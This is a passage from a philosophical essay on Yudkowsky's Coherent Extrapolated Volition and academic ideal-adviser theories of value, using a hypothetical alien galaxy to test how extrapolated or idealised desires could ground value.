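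*CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, an online critique, suggests first finding what humanity agrees on, then extrapolating only that, because people's ideas of who they wish they were may make them disagree more. This could make agreement easier to find, but it would be worse at counting things that nobody values yet. People who would come to value the galaxy by different routes might share no present wish from which the AI could derive that value.

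### The cheesecakes

The 2004 paper also considers values we could not understand. Yudkowsky imagines that our unimaginably distant future selves have an 80% chance of attaching a huge value to cheesecake, for no reason we can comprehend. He thinks this is probably a good reason to prevent people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but may not be a good reason to encourage them to fill their lives with cheesecake. Distance and spread should weaken "do this" much faster than they weaken "don't do that".

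He gives no formula, but a toy model with invented numbers shows how such a rule could work. Treat the 80% chance as support of 0.8 for the claim that cheesecake matters. Multiply it by a fraction k, the part of its force that remains after allowing for distance, and let the AI act only if the result is at least 0.5:

0.8 × k ≥ 0.5

If a warning keeps 90% of its force, the result is 0.72, and the AI protects the cheesecakes. If a positive aim keeps only 40%, the result is 0.32, and the AI leaves people's diets alone.

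With these numbers, a positive aim could never succeed at this distance, since even complete certainty would give only 0.4. Yudkowsky does not rule such aims out, but he wants "much higher standards of predictability and coherence" for them. If positive aims kept 60% of their force, the case for filling lives with cheesecake would still fail, at 0.48, but an aim with support of about 0.83 or more would succeed. A warning would need only about 0.56. We can represent greater distance by applying the fraction repeatedly. The warning about cheesecake is still just strong enough after four steps, at 0.52, but falls to 0.47 after five, so a sufficiently distant warning would also fail.

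There are reasons to discount distant values, even though extrapolated volition, as a theory of what is right, holds that something is no less valuable because its value is hard to explain to us. An 80% chance of huge value is normally an excellent reason to pursue something, but here the 80% is the AI's own estimate, and the further it extrapolates, the harder it is for anyone to check the result. Delay also usually does less harm than destruction. People who keep their cheesecakes can still learn what is so good about them and eat more later.

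Under these rules, CEV would more readily forbid the destruction of the alien galaxy than promote its goods elsewhere. Suppose humans want to dismantle the galaxy for raw materials, and the AI estimates an 80% chance that their distant future selves would treasure what goes on there. The AI would forbid this, but it would not fill the Milky Way with copies of the alien way of life or alter present humans so that they could enjoy it.

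This depends on what would otherwise happen. Yudkowsky's rules require less agreement to rule out a narrow range of possible futures than to direct humanity into a narrow range. If humans would otherwise leave the galaxy alone, stopping a single mining company rules out very little. But if they would otherwise spread through every galaxy they could reach, keeping them out of this one forever is a much larger intervention, and less clearly just a warning. Too many warnings could also be very restrictive. If our distant selves might prize almost anything, an AI that took every such possibility seriously would hardly let us use or remove anything.

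Yudkowsky suggests how a value we can't understand might eventually guide what we do. He asks what advice he would give to terrorists who were building a superintelligence and honestly feared that their own values might be mistaken. He thinks he and they could each advise the other to extrapolate everyone to a medium distance, which long argument could still bridge, and then let those extrapolated people decide whether to go further. He could accept handing the world to an incomprehensible volition, but he would want a reason he could understand. Humans might therefore promote the galaxy's goods without understanding them, if they could understand why they should trust the wiser people who did.

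### Why Yudkowsky demoted these rules

Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky says that he had confused describing a "Nice Place To Live" with describing an "initial dynamic", the procedure that the AI would run first to find out what humanity wants to happen next. Humanity might use this procedure to choose a different kind of AI, a constitution or something else entirely, and might not want to go on living under CEV.

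He decided that the rules about coherence and influence belonged mainly to the first purpose. As part of the initial dynamic, they would make important changes too hard. If every large change required overwhelming agreement, the programmers' first attempt could last a very long time just because it came first. A rule that forced people to compromise would be especially hard to remove, because they would have to compromise on how to remove it. So he wanted a strong enough agreement to be able to rewrite the whole procedure. The rules about coherence and influence could still appear in the initial dynamic, but only if they didn't get in the way of better rules.

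Humanity might therefore start with a preference for warnings and later drop it, or never adopt it. If people's extrapolated volitions strongly favoured actively promoting distant values, they could replace the original procedure with one that did so, and the galaxy's goods might then get much more than protection. Yudkowsky guesses that people would prefer something more modest, with the AI giving civilisation "emergency first aid" and not deciding their future for them. In that case, humans would have to discover for themselves what was good about the galaxy.

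In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a 2008 post, Yudkowsky still says that programmers should not give a friendly AI their own values. He describes the task as something more like combining the possible "reflective equilibria of the whole human species", meaning the views people might hold once their principles and particular judgements no longer conflicted. This suggests that he had not abandoned CEV, as some readers concluded from his joke, in the passage about the two purposes, that the CEV essay was already obsolete.

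Arbital calls CEV the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence if you are confident that you can give it very complicated goals. Its summary lists the same three improvements as the metaethical theory but omits growing up farther together. It recommends CEV for a second AI, after a first one has carried out a more limited task. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky says that teaching CEV to an AI at the first attempt is unworkable because what the AI would have to learn is "too weird and complicated".

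### Should the past have a veto?

Even if an AI could extrapolate our volition, its programmers might want to look at the result before letting it act. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should be able to veto the future, and imagines showing the America of 2000 to the America of 1800. Many white Americans would be horrified that federal law had imposed on every state the view that black people were people. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to this. With a veto, the people of 1800 might have kept slavery.

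Yudkowsky expects the future to horrify us as well, because it will be better than the present. But a worse future would horrify us too, so our horror is weak evidence of whether a future is better or worse. Vetoing any future that horrifies us would tend to exclude unfamiliar goods, but ignoring our horror altogether would remove a safeguard against a badly designed AI.

As a possible compromise, Yudkowsky suggested appointing a Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The Judge could stop the AI but could not adjust the outcome to suit himself. Yudkowsky wasn't sure a Judge would be necessary, but he thought nobody should trust the AI until they had seen that it could check its own work better than its programmers could.

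The Judge's job could be very difficult. If an AI extrapolated a six-month-old baby entirely from the baby's own mind, the result might be a kind of super-infant rather than an adult, because the baby's genes and parents are what lead it towards adulthood. Yudkowsky imagines a Judge who sees a future that treats infants this way, with weeping parents and wise philosophical justifications, and must decide whether to shut the AI down. He doesn't expect this to happen, but says that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get all ten right.

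Arbital applies the same problem to the Greeks. If they look at the outcome, they may reject it because it contains no glorious deaths in combat, but if they refuse on principle to look, an undetected mistake may turn their world into paperclips. One suggestion is to put the Judge in a room with explosives that go off if the Judge says no, so that the programmers learn nothing they could use to steer the next attempt.

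A Judge who saw humans giving up most of the universe to protect a bizarre alien civilisation would face the same difficulty. The humans might have discovered something wonderful there, or the extrapolation might have gone wrong. Stranger values would make it harder for the Judge to tell which had happened.

### If most people would not care

The AI might also work perfectly and find that most humans would never care about the beings in question. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that only 20% of people would turn out to be nice. The other 80% would not vote to harm themselves, but they might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent, sentient beings and torture them. The majority would lose nothing by allowing this, and the victims would have no vote. An alien galaxy could also go unprotected if the majority had a use for its raw materials.

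A correspondent quoted in the 2004 paper was uncomfortable that CEV left such questions to a majority. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could learn of an inalienable right only from the people who perceived it, and that programmers who wrote their own list of rights into the AI would be taking over the world. He expected that if he listed ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. He would let the programmers refuse to run CEV and try perhaps two other ways of extrapolating humanity, but not keep trying until they found an outcome they liked.

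Arbital describes a more elaborate safeguard, in which the AI would first extrapolate everyone and then separately extrapolate the people who had contributed to the project. The contributors' extrapolated volition could only accept or reject the result for everyone. If it rejected that result, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's volitions and welfare if it had unchecked power. If the contributors' volition rejected the new result too, the AI would shut down. Leaving out those parts would remove some of the selfishness that threatened the artificial beings. It would not necessarily help the galaxy, because people can be considerate to every other human and still be indifferent to aliens.

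The way in which people bargain can cause trouble even when nearly all of them are kind. In a note added to the Arbital entry in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection from Thomas Cederborg to one version of a bargaining model proposed by Nick Bostrom. The model lets people spend more of their influence on what matters most to them. In the version that Cederborg criticises, if they can't agree, someone chosen at random becomes dictator. Suppose that 1% of people are trolls who would really prefer to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as the heaven others would create is good. If heaven is worth 1 and nothing at all is worth 0, the average result of choosing a dictator at random is

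0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

Starting the bargaining from a random dictator is slightly worse than nothing for everyone except the trolls, so the trolls could demand all the resources in the universe in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky thinks this is more than enough reason not to start there, and adds that humans at their present level of intelligence probably should not try to implement CEV anyway. Such trolls would be a particular danger to the alien galaxy if other people came to love it, because they could then demand more for leaving it alone.

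## Ideal advisers: the same idea in academic philosophy

Before an AI could look for agreement among everyone's extrapolated volitions, it would have to work out what each person's extrapolated volition was. Philosophers had been asking a very similar question for more than a century, mostly without AI in mind. In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him. John Rawls and John Harsanyi later gave their own versions. In a 1995 attack on such theories, Connie Rosati named them "Ideal Advisor" theories, because they are based on what an improved version of a person would recommend to the person as he is.

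Most of these theories are about what is good for a particular person. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) supposes that he would love pineapple if he tasted it but has no desire to try any. Pineapple could still be good for him, which is hard to explain if his good depends only on the desires he has now. An ideal-adviser theory explains it by basing his good on what he would want if he knew what pineapple was like. The alien galaxy is a harder case, partly because its inhabitants' lives might be valuable without benefiting any particular human.

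### Correcting desires and giving advice

Richard Brandt's book *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) tests desires by a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, without anyone praising him, blaming him or offering him rewards. Brandt's definition is roughly this:

A desire is rational for a person if and only if it would survive this process, or the process would produce it.

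A man who has feared all dogs since one bit him as a child might lose most of his fear this way. The second half of the definition covers desires the person does not yet have. If dwelling on the facts about the alien galaxy would make someone want its inhabitants to flourish, that desire would be rational for him. But Brandt counted only available information, meaning roughly what the science of the day accepts and what public evidence supports. If nobody on Earth can yet find out what goes on in the galaxy, his test gives us no reason to care about it.

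Picturing facts vividly can also make people's desires worse. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined someone who pictures what happens inside people's bodies as they eat so clearly that he can no longer enjoy dinner with others. Likewise, humans who thought long enough about the aliens' slime might come to care less about them.

Another difficulty is that an improved person may want the wrong things for someone in our position. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, give the example of someone who wants to go to a film and needs to look up when it starts. Her fully informed self already knows the time and has no desire to look it up, so she would miss the film if she copied that self.

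Peter Railton's version avoids this by asking the improved self for advice. Call the actual person A. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines A+, who is A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, and no failures in reasoning about means to ends. The theory then says roughly:

X is good for A if and only if A+, an idealized version of A, would want A to seek X if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances.

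Railton imagines Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels ill and homesick and craves a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and although he also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids, he would want Lonnie to want them, or at least to act as if he did. Clear liquids are therefore good for Lonnie, even though he doesn't want them. Tad, another traveller in the same state, does want clear liquids, drinks them and perks up. Railton thinks we can explain the difference by saying that Tad's wants fitted his interests better.

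Michael Smith later described the choice as one between advice and example, using a case from Gary Watson. A man has just lost so badly at squash that he wants to hit his opponent with his racket. If he were fully rational, he would be calm and walk over to shake hands. But if he tries that in his present state, he may well hit his opponent, so his rational self would advise him to leave the court.

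The distinction between taking an improved self's advice and copying her also matters in the galaxy case. A greatly improved version of you might spend decades absorbed in alien music that would sound like noise to you. Copying her would mean going to the concerts, but she might advise you to keep the mining companies away from the musicians and leave the concerts to others.

On Railton's account, something is good for a person because of the underlying facts, not because the adviser wishes it. Clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, the tastes he has and could acquire, and the effects of dehydration. Railton calls such facts the "reduction basis" of Lonnie's interest and compares them with the physics of radioactive decay. Someone who knew all the relevant physics might judge that the probability of a certain rate of decay was one fifth, but the physics would make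 it one fifth whatever anyone judged. Yudkowsky's example of the grains of sand works the same way.

But Railton's formula defines what is good *for* someone, which is awkward when the adviser cares about others. Suppose A+ would want A to spend his savings protecting the galaxy. It would be odd to infer that being poor was good for A. Sobel notes that such theories usually count only some of a person's informed desires towards his own good, to leave room for self-sacrifice, and that philosophers have found it hard to say which desires should count.

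### Value in general

In the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), Smith starts from three plausible claims that seem to conflict. The first is that moral judgements express beliefs. The second is that anyone who makes a moral judgement has some motive to act on it, unless something like depression interferes. The third is that a motive requires a desire, which is different from a belief. Dispositional theories try to keep all three by saying that a moral belief is a belief about what we would favour under suitable conditions, where favouring something is a way of desiring it. Railton gives up the second claim, since he thinks a rational knave might know what justice requires and not care.

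David Lewis's contribution offers a definition for values of every kind. In the summary that accompanies its reprint, Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, says roughly that a thing of the right sort is a value just in case we would tend to value it if conditions were ideal. He took valuing something to be desiring to desire it. An addict may desire his drug but wish that he didn't, in which case he doesn't value it. The ideal condition is the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. Putting these together gives:

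X is a value if and only if we would desire to desire X, given the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with X.

Of the four theories, this one suits unfamiliar ways of life best. It can apply to a whole way of life or a state of the universe without specifying whom it benefits. It also supplies what is most often missing, a sense of what such a life is like. A survey team could list every event in the alien galaxy and still feel nothing, because they would have no idea what it was like to live there. Lewis thought that until someone can properly imagine life as a free spirit, without law, loyalty or love, whether he values such a life is little evidence of whether it is a value.

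Lewis defines valuing as desiring to desire, which also helps. A squeamish observer who imagined the aliens' lives well might still be unable to warm to them but wish that he could. On Lewis's definition, he would then value their lives. This resembles Yudkowsky's clause about being more the people we wished we were, though Lewis doesn't assume that the squeamishness has gone.

Imagination builds on experiences we have had, so a man who pictures himself floating in a cloud of gas is imagining how a human would experience it. If no human could imagine the aliens' lives any better than this, even the fullest acquaintance possible for us would be slight, and our reaction would be poor evidence about those lives. Lewis's theory would then require us to have better imaginations than we do, which brings back the problem of how far a person can change and still speak for himself.

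In *What Would Lewis Do?*, Nolan (2021) quotes Lewis's description of his position as "subjectivism with bells and whistles". Lewis denied that his theory makes different things valuable whenever people's dispositions differ, but admitted that it comes "too close for comfort". Yudkowsky addresses the same worry when he holds the speaker's present mind fixed to rule out the murder pill.

Smith wanted an account less dependent on the speaker. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), a fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes making his desires more coherent. There is a reason to do something in given circumstances only if *all* fully rational people would want it done in those circumstances. This is the advice model again, because the reason depends on what they would want someone in that position, with all his faults, to do.

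This condition is far stricter than Lewis's. If one rational person could fully understand the aliens and feel no wish to protect them, nobody would have a reason of Smith's kind to protect them. But if the condition were met, nobody could dismiss the reason as a matter of local taste. Smith thought reasoning would have to produce the convergence, and he allowed in the symposium that a dispositional theory might be right about what moral claims mean even if none of them were true. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) argues for an alternative approach with two moral principles, one resembling a rule of duty and the other a principle about producing good results. He also objects to justifying moral beliefs merely by making them cohere, because people who start with different intuitions could all end up justified.

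### Can anyone know enough to advise?

All of these theories rely on someone being very well informed, and from the late 1980s several critics questioned whether that idea made sense. David Velleman argued against Brandt that the same facts may affect a person's desires differently depending on whether they are presented in words, pictures, graphs or metaphors. A table of alien births and deaths, for example, would probably move people less than a film about one alien. Both could be accurate and, in their own way, vivid, so the instruction to represent the facts vividly does not determine which desires would result.

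Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the whole approach is unworkable. He argues that some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. For instance, a man who has commanded armies may be unable to find out what a quiet village life is like for someone who has never wanted anything else. Even if he moved to the village, his past as a general would affect how he experienced life there.

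Fifteen years later, in defence of informed desires, Sobel compared the search for a person's good with a careful test of ice cream, in which the taster cleanses his palate between flavours. To compare whole lives this way, the adviser would live one life, forget it through amnesia, live the next, and get all the memories back at the end. In 1994 Sobel had argued that this would not work. Remembering a life from a very different standpoint may be quite unlike living it, so the adviser could misjudge lives he had known well while living them. Recovering thousands of lives at once might also drive him mad. We could require that the adviser stay sane, but if anyone enough like you to speak for you would go mad, there would be no suitable adviser.

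Sobel raised two further problems. First, a person's outlook changes over time, so his informed selves at thirty and sixty may give conflicting advice. Second, an adviser used to a vastly richer existence might see an ordinary human's life much as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and decide that the human would be better off dead. The ordinary life might be good and seem unbearable only by comparison.

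Rosati's objections are partly about the adviser's authority. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, reports that one of her arguments starts from the claim that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. A stranger who shares my name and early memories may know everything and still give me no reason to take her word. Rosati also doubted that the idea of a fully informed person was coherent. People understand a life through their own temperament and interests, which let them appreciate some lives and prevent them from appreciating others. An adviser without any temperament would have no basis for preferring one life to another.

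Don Loeb, also in 1995, identified two intuitions behind full-information theories. One is that a person's good must have something to do with what can motivate her, and the other is that her informed motives are better than her uninformed ones. Both are easy to respect in Lonnie's case, because Lonnie needs to learn only one medical fact. But if a person has to live as thousands of other creatures to become informed, she may lose most of what originally motivated her.

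Rosati argued that a timid woman might have an ideal of boldness that conflicts with her current motives, and that the theory wrongly identifies her with those motives. Beaulieu replies in a 1997 thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, that the ideal is itself one of the woman's motives, so an adviser who starts from them will take it into account. Sarch (2010) rejects Rosati's starting point, the view that nothing can be good for a person in itself unless she is capable of caring about it, and finds that none of Rosati's five arguments for it succeeds. This helps defenders of ideal advisers only a little, because if something could be good for a person who could never care about it, there would be less reason to define her good by the wishes of any version of her.

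### A human life and an alien life

To see how serious the problem is, suppose a human adviser called Ruth has to rank two lives. In one, a woman raises two children and dies at eighty. In the other, a creature of thin gas spends a million years with ten thousand companions, maintaining a pattern for which humans have no word. The creature is attached to the pattern but to none of its companions, so it feels no loss when one of them disperses and another takes its place.

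If Ruth lived the alien's life with her human affections intact, she would grieve whenever a companion dispersed and would find the life unbearably sad, which it isn't for the alien. To learn what the life is like for the alien, she has to put those affections aside, but then she can no longer understand why the mother sat up all night with a sick child. If her affections don't return along with her memories, she may see the mother's eighty years as constant panic. If they do, she may be appalled at how calmly she let her companions vanish.

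Suppose she gives each life a mark out of ten from both standpoints. With her human affections, she gives the mother's life 8 and the alien's 3. Without them, she gives the mother's life 2 and the alien's 9. Adding the marks puts the alien's life ahead:

Mother: 8 + 2 = 10

Alien: 3 + 9 = 12

But nothing guarantees that a mark means the same in both states. If the marks she gives without her affections should count for half as much, the order is reversed:

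Mother: 8 + 1 = 9

Alien: 3 + 4.5 = 7.5

Ruth could look for a third standpoint from which to set the exchange rate, but she would have to justify using that standpoint. Philosophers have long had trouble comparing one person's well-being with another's, and a single adviser has the same trouble comparing different standpoints.

The result is less damaging if we only want to know whether the alien's life has value. Ruth gives it a positive mark from both standpoints, and no positive exchange rate could change that. She could also rank the lives if both standpoints preferred the same one, and she could confidently oppose destroying the creature and its companions for a trivial gain. But she can't use these marks to establish Yudkowsky's verdict that the galaxy is worth no less than our own, because that verdict is a comparison.

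The example also helps Lewis. His definition asks whether someone well acquainted with a thing would value it, and doesn't require her to hold every other life in mind at the same time. Ruth can become acquainted with the alien's life on Monday and the mother's on Tuesday, and both may meet the definition. But she still has to decide whether to trust the grief or the calm she felt on Monday.

### Doing without a single adviser

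These objections became relevant to AI because some people hoped to apply ideal-adviser theories to it. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine a genie that will return in fifty years and enforce, completely literally, whatever moral principles you give it. If you tell it to maximise pleasure, it may fill the universe with tiny minds repeating one pleasant experience. If you tell it to satisfy human desires, it may find it easier to rewire people so that they want only to lie on the ground. They recommend theories based on idealised preferences as a promising alternative. An ideal adviser helps in the second case, since few people's informed selves would want them to be rewired that way.

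Muehlhauser and Williamson ask whether Sobel's four objections also defeat CEV. They point out that an ideal-adviser theory is normally an account of what a person's good consists in, so it has to give a plausible answer in every case. CEV uses extrapolation to find out what is of value to people, and such a method can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong.

The extrapolation doesn't have to produce a single adviser. Muehlhauser and Williamson take up a proposal by Nick Bostrom and suggest simulating many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times in her life and along different paths of development. Some of these versions would sit in a parliament, where they would vote and trade with one another. The parliament would have to settle the conflict between Ruth at thirty and Ruth at sixty. Nobody needs to live thousands of lives or undergo amnesia, so the two objections to amnesia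 no longer apply. Muehlhauser and Williamson think the objection about being better off dead may still apply, since every member might look down on ordinary human life.

They also admit that no member would have experienced all the lives under discussion. Ruth's parliament might include one member who had lived like the alien and another who had lived like the mother, each overrating the life she knew. The outcome would also depend heavily on which members were included. If nine out of ten came from paths on which Ruth kept her human affections, the alien's way of life would usually lose the vote, although its one supporter could give up her influence on everything else to protect it. And if most paths led to madness, most members of a randomly chosen parliament would be mad. One reader of the article asked why anyone should accept a parliament inside one person when few philosophers accept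 it as the final answer to comparing the well-being of different people.

Yudkowsky, in a comment on the article, welcomes the parliament but questions whether living a life is always the best way to judge it. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin a wonderful idea, and he does not want that enthusiasm to count as a reason to give him any. He would rather judge possible experiences by his present values, including how much he now cares about acquiring new desires and satisfying them. This is a good reply to Sobel's claim that we must live some lives to judge them, at least when living the life would take over the person's judgment. It has a drawback in the case of the alien galaxy, because a human who judged the aliens' lives only by his present values might never discover what the aliens found in them.

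He also answers the objection that an ideal adviser might think we would be better off dead. People usually feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain, so an ordinary life looks dreadful to someone who has just lost a better one. This asymmetry also makes people's choices inconsistent, so an AI that was making a person's preferences consistent would have to remove it. The extrapolated person could then see that the ordinary person still enjoys everyday things.

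These replies do more for CEV than for the metaethical theory of extrapolated volition. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky says what "right" refers to, and if the result from Ruth's parliament changes with how its members are arranged, it is unclear which result the word refers to. A defender can say that the word is somewhat vague. Another reader of the article compared value with heaps of sand, and suggested that we should be suspicious of a theory that said exactly how many grains make a heap. Perhaps there is likewise no fact about whether the alien's life is better than the mother's, though it is definitely better than a life of constant pain. Such vagueness leaves many judgements intact. It is more worrying if different parliaments disagree about whether the alien's life has any value at all.

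Railton had offered a different solution in a footnote eight years before Sobel's article. If we had a general theory of how desires change with beliefs, we could apply it to the facts about A and stop talking about A+. The imaginary adviser would then be a convenient way of describing how someone would respond to information, so it wouldn't matter that nobody could hold that much information in mind. Railton also hoped we could get from A to A+ through a series of small changes of belief, each with a fairly definite effect, but he called it a "big 'if'" whether the order of the changes would matter. Sobel's example of the general in the village suggests that it sometimes does.

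If several improved selves are equally good, one may have to be chosen for some other reason. Horne (2022) discusses how reasons can fail to settle what an ideal self would want, and considers a democratic solution and one modelled on trusteeship. He concludes that the actual person is completely free to choose which ideal self to grant authority, and that some reflective people already deliberate in roughly this way. On this view, Ruth could decide for herself whether to listen to the version of her who had lived among the aliens. She would be making no mistake if she listened only to a version who had stayed at home, even if the other version would have given up almost anything to save the aliens.

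## The realist alternative: understanding reveals value that was already there

If Horne is right, Ruth makes no mistake when she ignores the version of herself who lived among the aliens. Robust realists think that value doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, so they believe she could be making a terrible mistake. If the aliens' lives are worth saving, a Ruth who learned all about them and still didn't care would have missed their value, even if no further learning or reflection would change her mind.

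### What robust realists believe

Philosophers often state the view in terms of normative reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of doing or wanting something. Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, discusses Attila Tanyi's list of realist claims. The list begins with the claims that there are facts about reasons, that statements about them can be true or false, that some of those statements are true, and that people who make them are expressing beliefs. Yudkowsky could accept all of this with "right" in place of "reasons". He rejects the next claim, that we cannot define such facts in other terms, because he thinks rightness is a computation. The last claim is that the facts are metaphysically weighty, which even the realist Derek Parfit denied. Jurjako points out that the list leaves out mind-independence, and this is what matters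 most for the alien galaxy.

The case for realism starts from what it is like to learn to value strangers. An official posted abroad might at first think the local songs are just noise. Twenty years later he knows the language and loves the songs. He thinks they were good all along and that he had been unable to appreciate them.

A volitional theorist can agree that the songs were always good, because it was always true that the official would come to love them. The realist therefore needs a harder case, in which the official could never have learned to love them. Even then, the songs seem to matter just as much, and the people who sang them certainly do. Yudkowsky can accept this too, because his theory evaluates imagined situations with a fixed function, set by the speaker's actual mind, as in the murder pill case.

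But we might be the ones who are incapable of learning. Suppose the alien galaxy contains something wonderful that human minds could never respond to, however much we improved them in ways we would accept. A realist can say that humans would then be wrong about the galaxy forever, while Yudkowsky could call the thing wonderful only if our function deferred to the minds that enjoyed it. Cosmopolitans are supposed to be humble about what they cannot understand, and realism leaves more room for that humility. But it is hard to think of an observation that would show which theory was right, since we have supposed that no human would ever notice what was missing.

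The feeling of discovery is not strong evidence for or against realism, since people who acquire a taste for olives also say they had been missing out. Michael Huemer argues more ambitiously for realism from the direction of moral progress, but his argument depends on whether reflection leads people to the same values.

Realism also faces a puzzle from Jurjako, who asks how facts as necessary as those of mathematics could come with weights that suit the practical problems of particular people. Sun (2026), in *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?*, doubts that this is a difficulty, because the facts can be specific to circumstances. For example, Sun has a reason to call his mother when she is expecting a call, but not when she is napping. Jurjako replies that this reason seems to come from Sun's caring about her, and that a man whose mother had always treated him badly might have no reason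 to call. This example supports Jurjako's view, but the galaxy example supports realism, because destroying the aliens seems like it could be a disaster even though nobody cares about them yet.

### The Euthyphro question

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. We can ask a similar question about the galaxy. Is it valuable because we would come to value it, or would we come to value it because it is valuable? People who give different answers could still agree on this:

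A thing is valuable if and only if we would come to value it if we understood it well enough.

A realist who accepts the statement thinks that understanding lets us reliably detect value that was already there, whereas a volitional theorist thinks that things are valuable because we would value them if we understood them better.

A volitional theorist can explain what is good about the galaxy without mentioning humans, although her answer can sound absurdly self-centred, as if the aliens' lives were good because of something about humans. She can talk about the music with ten thousand voices and the creatures who make it. She needs to mention humans only when someone asks why music counts towards value and paperclips don't.

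Yudkowsky can say, in a sense, that we would come to value the galaxy because it is valuable. On his theory, an improved human would value it because the function that "right" refers to favours it, much as a careful person counts six apples because there are six. The realist will reply that our minds are still the only reason that this function, and not the paperclip maximizer's, determines what is valuable.

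### Why charge the battery?

In *Why idealize?*, David Enoch (2005), a robust realist, turns the Euthyphro question into an argument against theories that consult improved versions of people. He begins with the example of checking that your watch has a charged battery when you want to know the time. This makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the reading, and a flat battery can make the reading wrong.

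If a watch's reading determined the time, a watch that stopped at noon would make it noon all day, and a new battery would not make the watch more accurate. We would not have the usual reason to maintain it.

Volitional theorists think that our responses make things valuable, yet they consult the responses of improved people rather than people as they are. A realist can easily explain why this is a good idea. If value is independent of us, an ignorant observer may misjudge the galaxy's value, and informing him makes his judgment more reliable. Enoch asks what reason a non-realist could have for consulting improved people.

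Enoch thinks the usual motives for volitional theories favour people's actual desires. Railton wanted a person's good to be something that could engage her, and Enoch takes this to mean the actual person. But theories based on actual desires give hopeless results, such as that the empty box was good for Fred. Enoch objects that philosophers idealise to avoid such results, without any independent reason for doing so.

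One defence of the patched theory is that it gives the right answers. Enoch replies that many theories could do that, so we need a further reason to believe this one. Lewis had suggested another defence, based on how people justify claims about value. When we are unsure whether something is good, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust the desires that result. Enoch thinks we do this because we believe, perhaps without noticing, that imagining a thing fully helps us detect a value it already has.

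He compares Lewis's defence with an atheist's theory of religious duty, on which an act is required if a prophet in ideal conditions would sense that it was. Believers may well consult prophets, but because they think prophets are good at finding out what God wants. The atheist can't use their practice to support a theory that leaves God out.

Enoch allows one exception, for someone who argues that our ordinary idea of value is confused and offers a replacement that keeps as much of it as possible. That person can choose an idealised theory without being ad hoc. Sobel notes that Brandt, Lewis and Railton all offered their theories in this spirit, so the exception is large. It may also cover Yudkowsky, since he gives up the idea of invisible tags and tries to save most of our other beliefs about rightness.

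### Sobel's reply

Sobel thinks volitional theories of a person's good don't need the exception. The improved person does track independent facts, but these are facts about what each option would be like, not about its value. Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to drink from a glass that, unknown to him, contains petrol. In a sense he wants what is in the glass, but only as he falsely imagines it. Sobel argues that if desires determine what is good for us, we should give authority to the ones that respond to their objects as they really are.

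Sobel also denies that a good I don't yet want must be alien to me. People visiting a new town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be very odd to refuse to ask because the desires they would form with local knowledge were not really theirs. He adds that philosophers who wanted to rig a theory to give the answers they liked would hardly have chosen one whose answers are so difficult to work out.

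This seems to me a good defence of giving people more information, but the galaxy may require other changes too.

A squeamish observer could know exactly what the aliens' slime is like and still find them repulsive. If we leave his squeamishness out of the extrapolation because he wishes he didn't have it, we are relying on his ideals as well as on the facts. Sobel's rationale doesn't explain why those ideals should have authority over his disgust.

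Enoch was not persuaded even about information. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, he renews the complaint that these philosophers usually privilege some of our actual responses instead of counting them all. In 2018 he reviewed *From Valuing To Value*, Sobel's defence of subjectivism. A realist could press the complaint by asking why accuracy should give a desire authority, when a torturer's desire may rest on a perfectly accurate understanding of his victim's pain. Sobel can answer that he was explaining what is good for the torturer, and that nobody has to approve of it. That is a fair answer for a theory of a person's good, but a theory of what is valuable in general needs something more.

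Donald Hubin defends an alternative theory that counts only the intrinsic desires people actually have, and uses information only to find out what would satisfy them. It deals easily with Fred and the petrol. But on this theory, an alien way of life that we could value only by gaining a new basic value would have no claim on us. Enoch adds that Hubin also has to explain why some actual desires count and others don't.

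### Colours and jokes

In *Normative reasons from a naturalistic point of view* (Jurjako, 2024), Marko Jurjako tries to show that idealising makes sense even when the fact depends on our responses. His main example is colour. Lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look exactly the same to us. Hues also form a circle, whereas wavelengths lie along a line. For reasons like these, some philosophers think that to be red is roughly to be disposed to look red to normal observers in normal light.

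Suppose they are right, and you see a red BMW at night under sodium lamps. It doesn't look red, so you wait for daylight to judge what colour it is. You have a good reason to wait even though the car's colour depends on how it looks to people, because daylight is one of the conditions that fix its colour. Jurjako thinks we can likewise have a good reason to consult our informed and rational selves, even if their responses determine what reasons we have.

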